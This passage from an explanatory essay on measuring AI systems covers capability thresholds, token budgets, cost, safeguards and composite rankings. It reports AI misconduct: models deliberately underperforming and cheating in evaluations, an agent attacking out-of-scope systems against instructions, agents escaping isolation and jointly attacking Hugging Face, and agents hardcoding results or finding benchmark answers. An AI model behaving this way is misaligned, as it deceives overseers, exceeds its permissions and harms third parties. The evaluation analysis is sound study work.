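Field studies are slow and expensive by comparison. At $150 an hour, the developers' time alone in METR's first trial would have cost about $74,000, and the tools it tested were soon out of date. A study can randomise by developer instead of by task, so each person either always or never uses AI. This prevents developers from holding back individual tasks, but it gives people who dislike working without AI even more reason to refuse to take part, and the study needs more participants to detect the same effect.

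A company about to introduce an AI tool can avoid some of these problems by choosing at random which teams get it first. The teams still waiting would provide the comparison that He and colleagues had to estimate from developers' own choices. The company would have to delay the tool for some teams and track releases, service failures and review time as well as pull requests. It would then learn whether the tool helps its own staff with their work, which no public benchmark can measure.

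## What safety evaluations miss when they track one capability

Developers of the most capable AI models also use tests to decide how tightly to restrict them. A developer that underestimates a dangerous ability may release the model without enough protection. These tests usually track one ability at a time, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. The result doesn't include what an attempt costs, how long it takes, how many agents take part, or whether the model would attempt this without being asked.

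### From a test result to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to adding safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and even during development for a Critical one. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the document doesn't detail the tests behind these decisions. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

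That month, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI treated that uncertainty as reason enough to tighten its internal controls. By September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this means that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That description includes autonomy but sets no limit on money or time. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*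 reports.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy similarly matched each capability level with required safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies mainly on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with rules for outside review. Unlike a yes-or-no threshold, a written report leaves room to weigh cost, speed and context alongside a capability result.

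### The argument for testing capability alone

If a model can't do a dangerous task even with generous funding and expert help, its price and speed don't matter. A developer can then argue that the model is safe without predicting who might misuse it or how well its safeguards will hold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a template for such "inability" arguments in 2024. These arguments form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

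Leaving cost out of the threshold can also be the more cautious choice, because a threshold based only on capability is harder to evade. If cost were included, a developer could excuse a dangerous ability as too expensive to use, and that excuse would no longer hold once prices fell.

The argument works only if the evaluator gave the model a large enough budget, tested it in a setting no harder than the one a misuser would face, allowed for falling costs, and ran enough attempts. If a model's true success rate on a task is 2%, it has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of failing all of its first 50 attempts. An evaluator would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

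A capability evaluation also depends on the model trying to do well. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It says this evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra would do this unprompted. Still, a failed test is weaker evidence of inability for Astra than for a model that couldn't hide a lack of effort. Cheating can inflate scores, because a harness that checks only the final answer may count a cheat as a success. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

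### How much budget is enough

Evaluators limit the number of tokens an agent can use on each task, partly to control costs. Until recently a higher limit rarely made much difference, because agents got stuck early. AISI and the security company Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that this had changed for models released from about November 2025. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

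AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a capability threshold. An evaluation that stopped at 2 million tokens would measure only a sixth of the success rate the model might reach with 25 times the budget. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points, and another doubling, to 100 million tokens, would bring the model to about 35%.

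A fixed token limit can affect forecasts by making progress look slower, as well as making each model look weaker. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' 80% time horizons on cyber tasks. For the most capable models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

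A low token limit is still useful for comparing models. AISI kept the 2.5-million-token limit in its tracking of time horizons because, without it, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. It accepted that the limit, together with a simple scaffold, understated what the models could do. That is reasonable for measuring a trend, but the results can't show that a model is unable to do a task.

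Larger token budgets don't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. In cybersecurity, AISI's samples were large enough to show that extra tokens help, but too small to estimate exact success rates.

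A single long run is affordable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000 per model. It is harder to know when to stop, because a model may still be improving when the budget runs out. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI is now trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. If they do, the model's measured score is only a lower bound on its capability.

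### Test networks and real ones

When a safety test is easier than the real task, failing it is strong evidence that a model can't do the task, but passing it is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. A pass is strong evidence of danger when the test is at least as hard as the real task.

One example is AISI's Zero Energy cyber range, a simulated network for security tests that represents a company with modern defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. No human defenders were watching, some protections were off, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

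These conditions all helped the models, so Astra's success doesn't prove that it could defeat an organisation with a capable security team, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also pointed out. Sol's failure is more informative because the conditions were favourable, although a larger budget, a better scaffold or human guidance might still have changed the result.

### When falling costs undo a result

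A test result also gets out of date as cheaper models catch up. Some of them are open models, whose developers can't withdraw them or monitor every user once the parameters are public. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI then compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

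| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |

Every success rate in the table is 100%, but DeepSeek's model did the work for about a forty-fifth of the price of Opus 4.5. Both models could do these tasks, so the saving may not extend to harder ones. On a longer simulated attack, DeepSeek's model got less far than Opus 4.5. The table also uses advertised prices, although AISI used other hosts for the open models.

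An evaluator can allow for such a fall in cost by testing with more money than a misuser would spend today. If a likely misuser would spend $10 per attempt, a 45-fold fall would let that $10 buy work that now costs about $450. A model that fails with a $10 budget but succeeds with $450 may be safe at present prices, but the developer shouldn't rely on that result for long.

### Why success rate can't rank risk above a threshold

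When two systems can both do a harmful task, the one with the higher success rate isn't necessarily more dangerous. Suppose someone has $10,000 and an automatic way to check whether an attempt has worked. One system succeeds 2% of the time at $1 per attempt, and another succeeds 40% of the time at $100 per attempt. On average, the $10,000 would buy 200 successes from the first system and 40 from the second.

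| | Cheap system | Expensive system |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 2% | 40% |
| Attempts for $10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Expected successes | 200 | 40 |
| Expected successes if each check costs $20 | about 10 | about 33 |

If checking results is free, the expected number of successes is the budget divided by the cost per success, which is $50 for the cheap system and $250 for the expensive one. Cost per success is the right measure for a misuser who can discard failures. It was a poor guide for the buyers discussed earlier because they had to pay to repair theirs.

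The order reverses if a person has to check every attempt and each check costs more than about $4.20, because the expensive system then produces more successes for the same money. The expensive system is also more dangerous if one failed attempt would alert the target and end the campaign, because its first attempt has a 40% chance of working, compared with 2% for the cheap system. The calculation also assumes that successes are spread over all the targets. If the cheap system can only succeed against the same 2% of them, extra attempts on the others achieve nothing.

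The Zero Energy results show that models with a 100% success rate can still differ widely in cost and speed. GPT-6 Astra took a median of $429 and 42.6 hours per solution, while GPT-6.2 Astra's medians were $168 and 15.4 hours. At those prices, $10,000 would pay for about 23 solutions with the older model and nearly 60 with the newer one. A threshold correctly separates both models from Sol, but it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is much cheaper to use at scale.

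### Whether a model stays within its instructions

A capability test measures what a model can do when asked. In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether models would attack systems they had no permission to touch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The test was a simulation that touched no live systems, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity.

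The completion rate depends on both how often a model attempts an attack and how able it is to finish one. If two models each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and one finished 90% of its attempts while the other finished 20%, their completion rates would be 27% and 6%. AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned activity in general more often than the older models, so ability alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Counting attempts and completions separately would show how much of the gap comes from more frequent attempts and how much from greater ability.

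Other measures of the same behaviour give a different ranking. A test that counted only requests for permission before attacking would have made Astra look like the most careful of the three models, because it often asked and the two older models never did. When Astra asked, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both results can be right, since a model may behave better on ordinary coding work and worse in a security exercise that gives it more reason to attack. An average over the coding tasks would miss a problem confined to the security exercise. AISI says the main limitation of its test is that a model may behave differently if it notices it is in a simulation, so the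 true rate could be higher or lower than the measured one.

### More than one agent

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke out and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. METR's August account describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

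A single-agent score doesn't measure how many agents are running or whether they can cooperate. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, also misses cooperation when it treats attempts as independent. Agents that share what they have learned can build on each other's work, so 700 of them may achieve something that no single agent could in 700 separate attempts. They might also all repeat the same mistake. Only a test with a group of agents can show which is more likely.

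A capability score also can't show whether a test environment will contain the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing, the isolation of a model from other systems, as their only protection. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. This tests the containment and the models together, so the result has to be updated when either changes.

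### A biology trial and its secondary results

A single main result can also hide a lot in an uplift study, which tests how much AI helps people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet. The primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance, was completing a sequence of laboratory tasks. 5.2% of the AI group did so, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

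Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even if AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. The endpoint also doesn't measure partial progress, so someone who finished every step but the last counts the same as someone who never started.

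The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and an analysis that the researchers added afterwards estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Neither result is strong evidence that AI helped. The 95% interval for the estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing success as well as with a large benefit. If AI had no effect, the AI group would still do better on at least four of five independent tasks about 19% of the time. Choosing an analysis after seeing the data also risks selective reporting, which a primary measure is meant to prevent.

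The primary result limits how large the benefit could have been. If AI had made each of three consecutive steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the completion rate would have been about 2.7 times as high, and about 14 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but poor evidence against a small one. It can't show what the models of late 2026 would do for the same people.

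### Safety scores that follow general capability

Developers also publish scores on safety benchmarks, which may add less information than their names suggest. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of many models a single capability score based on ordinary capability benchmarks, then checked how closely safety benchmark scores followed it. Many followed it closely, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could raise such a score by improving the model's general capability and then present the increase as progress in safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

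Whether a safety measure follows capability can depend as much on its formula as on its topic. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the result, closely followed capability, while a measure of calibration error did not. The Brier score is also why Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score depends partly on accuracy.

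A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off whatever the cause. The correlation also depends on which models are sampled, as correlations do in Epoch AI's comparisons of benchmarks. The correlation test by Ren and colleagues is most useful for deciding where to put research effort, because a safety property that improves with capability needs less separate work than one that stays flat or gets worse.

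Staying within scope may belong to the second group. In AISI's test, the rate of completed attacks rose with each newer OpenAI model. Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that safety need not improve as models become more capable.

### What safeguards cost

If a safety evaluation measures only how many harmful requests a safeguard stops, a model that refuses everything would score 100%. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 99% of malicious requests but also refuses 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 malicious ones and refuse almost 10,000 legitimate ones.

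OpenAI's system card for Astra plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, so readers can see whether a gain in one came with a loss in the other. Astra did better than its predecessors on both. The card's safety tests use deliberately difficult prompts and run without the outer safeguards that customers encounter, so their error rates are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often things go wrong in ordinary use.

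An average can also overstate protection against somebody who keeps trying. OpenAI reports that resistance to one kind of prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions for an agent, improved from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. If attempts were independent, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would rise from about 2% to 81%, which still leaves a 19% chance that at least one gets through. For some other attacks, OpenAI reports a worst-case figure, which counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt within a given budget. This is pass^k applied to defense, and it suits a safeguard better than an average does.

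Safeguards also use computing power and time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. If a provider passed a 20% increase on to customers in full, a $5 task would cost $6. OpenAI also acknowledges that its new safety reviews slow releases. The safeguards may still be worthwhile, but two systems that stop the same share of attacks can differ considerably in price and in how often they turn away legitimate users. A developer is more likely to keep a safeguard that it can afford to run on every request.

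### Budget and context in the EU Code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices line up with the Code and with Californian law. It says its definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so passing an assessment under one framework doesn't guarantee passing under the other.

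Developers who sign the Code's safety chapter agree to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic misuser could, for example by adjusting the computing power, scaffold and tools. They also agree to test the model under the conditions in which they expect people to use it, and to give evaluators enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The chapter lists scalability, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems as possible sources of risk, so an assessment that follows it should look beyond a single agent's success rate.

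The Code doesn't set a minimum number of tokens or dollars. A fixed number would soon be out of date, and a budget that is ample for a short medical question would be far too small for a simulated network attack. But without a minimum, two developers could both claim to follow the Code after testing similar models with very different budgets. One of AISI's ranges represents about 20 hours of expert work, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If one developer stopped at 10 million tokens and another at 100 million, they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and an outsider could tell why only if both had published their limits.

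## Designing and combining measures across dimensions

Evaluators can avoid many disputes by setting budgets, metrics and test conditions before the first run. They also need to decide by then how to combine the results, because that choice can determine which system ranks first.

### From a decision to a test plan

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle 100,000 refund requests over the next year. It could plan its test in six steps:

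1. Name the decision. The retailer has to choose between two agents, so it doesn't need to rank every model on the market.
2. Fix one primary metric in advance. Here, that is the share of requests the agent resolves correctly, which the retailer checks in its order database.
3. Choose a few secondary metrics that could change the decision, such as cost per request, time to completion and the number of refunds paid by mistake. If the retailer would buy the same agent whatever its writing style, it can leave style out.
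4. Record tokens, money, time and human interventions for every run, including failed ones, and run each request several times.
5. Set limits. The retailer might reject any agent that takes more than two minutes on over 5% of requests, or that wrongly pays more than one refund in 1,000.
6. Publish all the results, including those on which the winning agent did badly.

Repeated runs can make a result look more certain than it is. Krishnamachari warns against pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations as if they were independent. Suppose an agent always solves the same 70 of 100 test requests, and the retailer runs each request ten times. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for the success rate. But the test has only 100 different requests, so the standard error is about 4.6 points. The retailer should average the ten runs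 of each request and calculate the uncertainty from those 100 averages. Extra runs show how consistent the agent is on those requests, but the retailer needs more requests to better estimate how the agent will do on others.

Krishnamachari also recommends testing both systems on the same cases and shuffling the order of the runs. If one agent ran in the morning and the other in the evening, a busy server could make an equally fast agent look slower.

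### Five rules and two agents

Agents A and B from the first section show how much the choice of rule matters. At their original prices, A solves 80% of tasks at $4 per attempt and B solves 70% at $1. In the table, *p* is the success rate, *c* is the cost per attempt, and *K* is how many dollars more a success is worth than a failure.

| Method | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto frontier | Keep every system that no other system dominates | Both |
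| Fixed budget | Highest *p* with *c* within the budget | B at $2, A at $5 |
| Hard limits | Highest *p* among systems that meet every limit | A, unless it breaks a limit |
| Exchange rate | Highest *Kp* − *c* | A if *K* is above $30 |
| Composite | Highest average of rescaled accuracy and cost | Tie |

The frontier requires no judgement about what a success is worth, but it often leaves too many systems to choose from. If ten systems' results on each dimension are unrelated to their results on the others, about three systems will be on the frontier when there are two dimensions, five when there are three, and eight when there are five. Fewer systems will be on the frontier if the dimensions tend to improve together, and more if they trade off.

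A fixed budget produces a ranking, but the order may change with the budget. Agents also get no credit for spending less than the limit. With a $5 budget, A ranks above B even for a buyer who gains only $10 from each success and would do better with B. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) mentions EfficientQA, a question-answering competition, as one of the few contests at the time that took running costs into account. An evaluator who has recorded each run's spending can work out how many tasks an agent had solved by the time it reached $1, $2 or $5, and publish the whole curve. The curve may understate the performance of an agent that would have worked more economically if it had known the limit.

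Hard limits suit failures that good results on other measures shouldn't excuse. However, they can eliminate a system over a tiny difference, such as taking 121 seconds when the limit is 120. Limits on rare events also need a lot of data. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*. The retailer would therefore need about 3,000 runs without a wrongly paid refund to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. If it can't do that many runs, it could require a person to approve refunds until it has enough evidence.

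### A composite that losing systems can reverse

A composite combines several measures into one number. Because dollars and percentages have different units, evaluators often rescale each measure so that the worst system in the comparison scores 0 and the best scores 1:

rescaled result = (result − worst) / (best − worst)

When only A and B are compared, A scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for cost, and B scores the reverse. With equal weights, both average 0.5. The evaluator could then add a poor agent, either C, which solves 50% at $4, or D, which solves 70% at $31.

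| Systems compared | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| A, B and D | 0.95 | 0.50 |

C widens the accuracy range from 10 points to 30, which moves B from the bottom of the accuracy scale to two-thirds of the way up and raises its average to (0.67 + 1)/2, or 0.83. D widens the cost range from $3 to $30, which raises A's cost score from 0 to 0.9 and its average to (1 + 0.9)/2, or 0.95.

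Both A and B dominate C and D, so no sensible buyer would choose C or D. Yet adding C makes B the winner, and adding D makes A the winner, although A and B have not changed. A developer could exploit this by entering a deliberately bad system to help its good one.

The evaluator can prevent the reversal by fixing the ends of each scale in advance. Suppose accuracy always runs from 0% to 100% and cost from $0 to $10. B then wins by 0.80 to 0.70, whichever other systems are compared. If the cost scale runs to $50 instead, A wins by 0.86 to 0.84. The winner changes when the top of the cost scale is $30, the same threshold as in the exchange-rate rule. An evaluator who picks $10 or $50 because it is a round number may not notice that this choice also sets how much a failure matters.

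### CLEAR and its borrowed figures

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposed CLEAR, a composite measure for companies that combines cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. Efficacy is the success rate, assurance covers security and obeying company policy, and reliability is the chance of several successes in a row. Each dimension has a default weight of 0.2, which users can change. Mehta tested six agents on 300 business tasks.

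Equal weights don't give the five measures equal influence. CLEAR rescales cost and latency so that they run from 0 to 1 across the agents, but it leaves success rates unchanged. The six success rates range from 68.7% to 74.1%, so the best agent gains only 0.011 over the worst from efficacy. The cheapest gains 0.2 over the most expensive from cost, more than 18 times as much.

Mehta calls policy violations "hard failures" and warns that a single unauthorised disclosure can outweigh otherwise perfect performance, but the composite score averages violations with the other measures. An agent that breaks policy in an additional 10% of the actions where policy matters loses 0.02 points. Given the range of costs in Mehta's table, it could make up that loss by costing 49 cents less per task. A hard limit on violations would fit Mehta's description better.

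Two of the paper's best-known figures come from other people's work. One is a 50-fold difference in cost, from $0.10 to $5.00 per task, between agents of similar accuracy. Mehta credits it to *AI Agents That Matter*, but his own agents cost from $0.27 to $5.12, a 19-fold difference. The earlier paper's HumanEval comparison has a ratio close to 50, with LATS costing 55 times as much as warming. But those costs were about 82 cents and 1.5 cents per problem, so they don't explain Mehta's dollar amounts.

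Mehta also cites a fall in success from 60% on a single run to 25% over eight consecutive runs, which comes from earlier tests of GPT-4 agents on τ-bench. His own agents fell much less, from 68–74% to 52–73%. One of them, a model trained for the company tasks, had a higher rate for eight successes in a row (72.8%) than for one (70.3%), which is impossible on the same tasks. Mehta repeated only 60 of the 300 tasks, so the two figures may describe different samples, in which case the difference between them doesn't measure a loss of consistency.

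The paper's Pareto frontier also contradicts its table. Mehta puts the agent ReAct-GPT-o3 on the frontier, although the specially trained model beats it on all five measures. He describes another agent, Reflexion, as dominated, but it has the highest success rate, so no other agent can dominate it.

Mehta's validation is more encouraging. Fifteen people who lead AI projects rated whether the agents were ready for use, and their ratings correlated more strongly with CLEAR (0.83) than with the success rate alone (0.41). This suggests that people who deploy agents care about more than success rates, but Mehta didn't track any agent after deployment, so the study can't support the paper's claim that CLEAR predicts "production success". Kapoor and colleagues' results on cost and Rabanser and colleagues' results on consistency are better evidence for measuring those dimensions.

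### HELM and average ranks

An evaluator can avoid rescaling by counting wins. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, a large evaluation suite from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and tested 30 models on 16 core sets of tasks. The team planned to measure accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency on every set, and did so for 98 of the 112 pairings of task set and measure. They wanted all seven measured in the same situations so that tradeoffs would be visible and accuracy wouldn't overshadow the other measures.

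To summarise a metric over many tasks, HELM used the mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting, includes a proof that this gives the same order as the average rank. If there are *M* models and a model's average rank is *r*, its mean win rate is

*W* = 1 − (*r* − 1)/(*M* − 1)

With ten models, an average rank of 4 gives a win rate of about 67%.

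Win rates discard the size of each win, a drawback that *InstructEval* (2023) points out. They can also change when other models join, as this invented example shows:

| Model | Scores on three tasks | Mean score | Win rate, X and Y only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60, 60, 20 | 46.7 | 67% | 67% |
| Y | 59, 59, 50 | 56.0 | 33% | 78% |
| Z | 40, 40, 40 | 40.0 | – | 44% |
| W | 35, 35, 35 | 35.0 | – | 11% |

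When only X and Y compete, X has the higher win rate because it leads by one point on two tasks, even though it trails by 30 points on the third. Adding Z and W puts Y first, even though Y beats both of them on every task. Z and W score between X and Y on the third task, so the win rate now reflects more of X's poor result there.

HELM's developers had similar reasons for replacing the mean win rate with the mean score in *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025). Win rates depend on which models are compared and can change when scores barely differ. The mean score has the opposite weakness, since one large lead can decide the ranking. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, mainly because of its mathematics result, while other models led each of the remaining four tests. HELM entered maintenance mode in June 2026 and is no longer under active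 development, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### Exchange rates between metrics

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that a leaderboard should reflect what its readers value. Ma and colleagues built on this argument with Dynaboard, a website that ran language models on identical hardware and measured their performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. Dynaboard converted every metric into points of performance and combined them into one score, the Dynascore.

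To find the exchange rate for a metric *M*, such as memory saved, Dynaboard sorts the models by performance. For each neighbouring pair, it divides the difference in *M* by the difference in performance, ignoring the sign, and then averages the results. If the average is half a gigabyte per point of performance, each gigabyte saved is worth two points. The score is then

Dynascore = Σ *w*ₘ · *M* / rate(*M*)

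where *w*ₘ is the metric's weight. By default, performance gets half the weight and the other metrics share the rest.

Ma and colleagues chose Dynascore over averaging z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result is from the mean. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, averaging z-scores ranked the language model T5 below a program that gave the same answer to every question. T5's performance score was 67% and the program's was 32%, but T5 used unusually large amounts of memory. Dynascore ranked T5 well ahead of the program.

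Dynascore can reward a useless system. On the sentiment task, a program that always gives the same answer scored 57.9, while a simple text classifier called FastText scored 57.4, although FastText was much more accurate (53% against 36%). The program gets 100% on both fairness and robustness because Dynaboard measured them by changing names, pronouns or spelling and checking whether the answer changed.

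The bigger problem is that Ma and colleagues estimate the exchange rate from the models that developers happened to submit, though they want it to approximate what users would give up for better performance. They acknowledge that scores can change as models are added. Even models that nobody should buy can reverse the order, as they can with a composite. Suppose A and B are judged on performance and on money saved out of $5, with equal weights, and tie at 41.7. Adding an agent that B dominates can break the tie either way. One that solves 50% at $4 puts B ahead by 43.9 to 42.2, while one that solves 69% at $4 instead puts A ahead by 40.3 to 36.2.

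It helps that users can adjust Dynaboard's weights. When Ma and colleagues gave speed and memory more weight in the sentiment task, FastText replaced T5 in third place. But these weights are applied to an exchange rate between metrics that already depends on the other models.

A buyer can avoid this by stating the exchange rate, as *K* in the rule *Kp* − *c*. Adding other agents to the comparison then doesn't change the values of A and B. But the retailer may not know *K*, and one figure can't represent both a polite refusal and a leaked credit card number. It would do better to set limits on severe failures first, then use *K* to choose among the agents that meet them. It should also report that the choice changes at *K* = $30, so that readers with a different estimate of *K* can use the results.

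### Finding dimensions nobody listed

A test plan built from a list of metrics will miss anything nobody thought to list. Agents' logs are a good place to look for what was missed, because the harness has usually saved them already.

Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs from their Holistic Agent Leaderboard with Docent, which uses a language model to look for behaviour that researchers have described. They analysed 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, covering web research, scientific programming and the reproduction of published studies. They looked for instruction violations, tool failures, self-correction, checking of results, obstacles in the test environment, and shortcuts.

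In eight cases, agents in the web-research test found the benchmark's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. On the other two benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the automatic tests. Some agents also used the wrong credit card in flight-booking tasks, apparently from a fourth benchmark. In a success rate, booking with the wrong card counts the same as declining to book.

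The logs also showed faults in the evaluation itself. One customer-service scaffold included examples from the test, so Kapoor and colleagues discarded its results after paying for the runs. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent had encountered at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, but the failure rate partly reflects problems with the test environment.

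Developers can also use log analysis to find possible ways to improve agents. Agents that checked their work, for example by writing tests or comparing search results, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may not have caused the success, because more capable models may check more often and easier tasks may leave more time for it. A developer could test this by requiring checks in a random half of the runs.

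However, Docent can find only what somebody has asked it to look for. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed a sample of the transcripts it flagged, which shows how often it raises false alarms but not how much it misses. People also need to read transcripts chosen at random, including successful ones. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of runs, someone who reads 59 random transcripts has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, though they still have to recognise it as a problem.

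Another clue is demand that price and benchmark scores don't explain, such as programmers' preference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet over a cheaper, higher-scoring rival. An evaluator can predict each model's use from its price and scores, find the models that customers use much more or less than predicted, and ask those customers why. Their answers suggest what to test but don't prove the cause, because people can be wrong about how a tool helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial were.

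User complaints reveal problems that appear only after release, but evaluators need to divide their number by the amount of use. An agent with 30 complaints in 10,000 conversations has a complaint rate of 0.3%, half the rate of an agent with 12 complaints in 2,000. Complaints also miss harm that users don't notice, such as a refund that was slightly too small, and people who stop using the product without complaining. Surveying a random sample of customers and checking a random sample of finished work would catch some of these cases.

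Incident reports are better for rare and serious failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Published incidents are too few and too selectively reported to estimate a failure rate from, so evaluators should use them to design tests.

Once an evaluator has found a possible new dimension, the evaluator should define it in a way that other people can apply. For the wrong-card problem, the evaluator could count every purchase made with a card the user hadn't approved, and check whether two people labelling the same sample agree. The evaluator should then measure the rate on new runs. The original logs are a poor source for that estimate because the behaviour was noticed there for being unusually visible. If the result could change a decision, the evaluator should add the measure to the next test plan.

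### Objections to measuring more

Measuring more dimensions can be expensive. Liang and colleagues spent about $38,000 on commercial models and 19,500 hours of processor time on open ones. On HAL, an average run cost $13 on the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on the most expensive. Kapoor and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 4.1 on the most expensive benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Running every evaluation five times would multiply these costs by five.

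An evaluator can limit the number of runs by repeating only a sample of tasks, as Mehta did. Running 60 tasks ten times takes 600 runs, while running all 300 ten times would take 3,000. Whether a measurement is worth making depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much that change would gain. If further testing has a 10% chance of moving the retailer to an agent worth $2 more per request, it is worth up to $20,000 over 100,000 requests. It is worth up to $20 to someone with 100 requests, who should use published results instead.

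Developers can also game the new measures. A common way to game an accuracy score is to train a model on the test. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a suite's tasks a developer would have to train on to take first place. They took each model in turn as the cheat and assumed that training on a task would make it the best at that task. These are the medians:

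| Method of ranking | 24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models | 57 exam subjects, 22 models |
|---|---|---|
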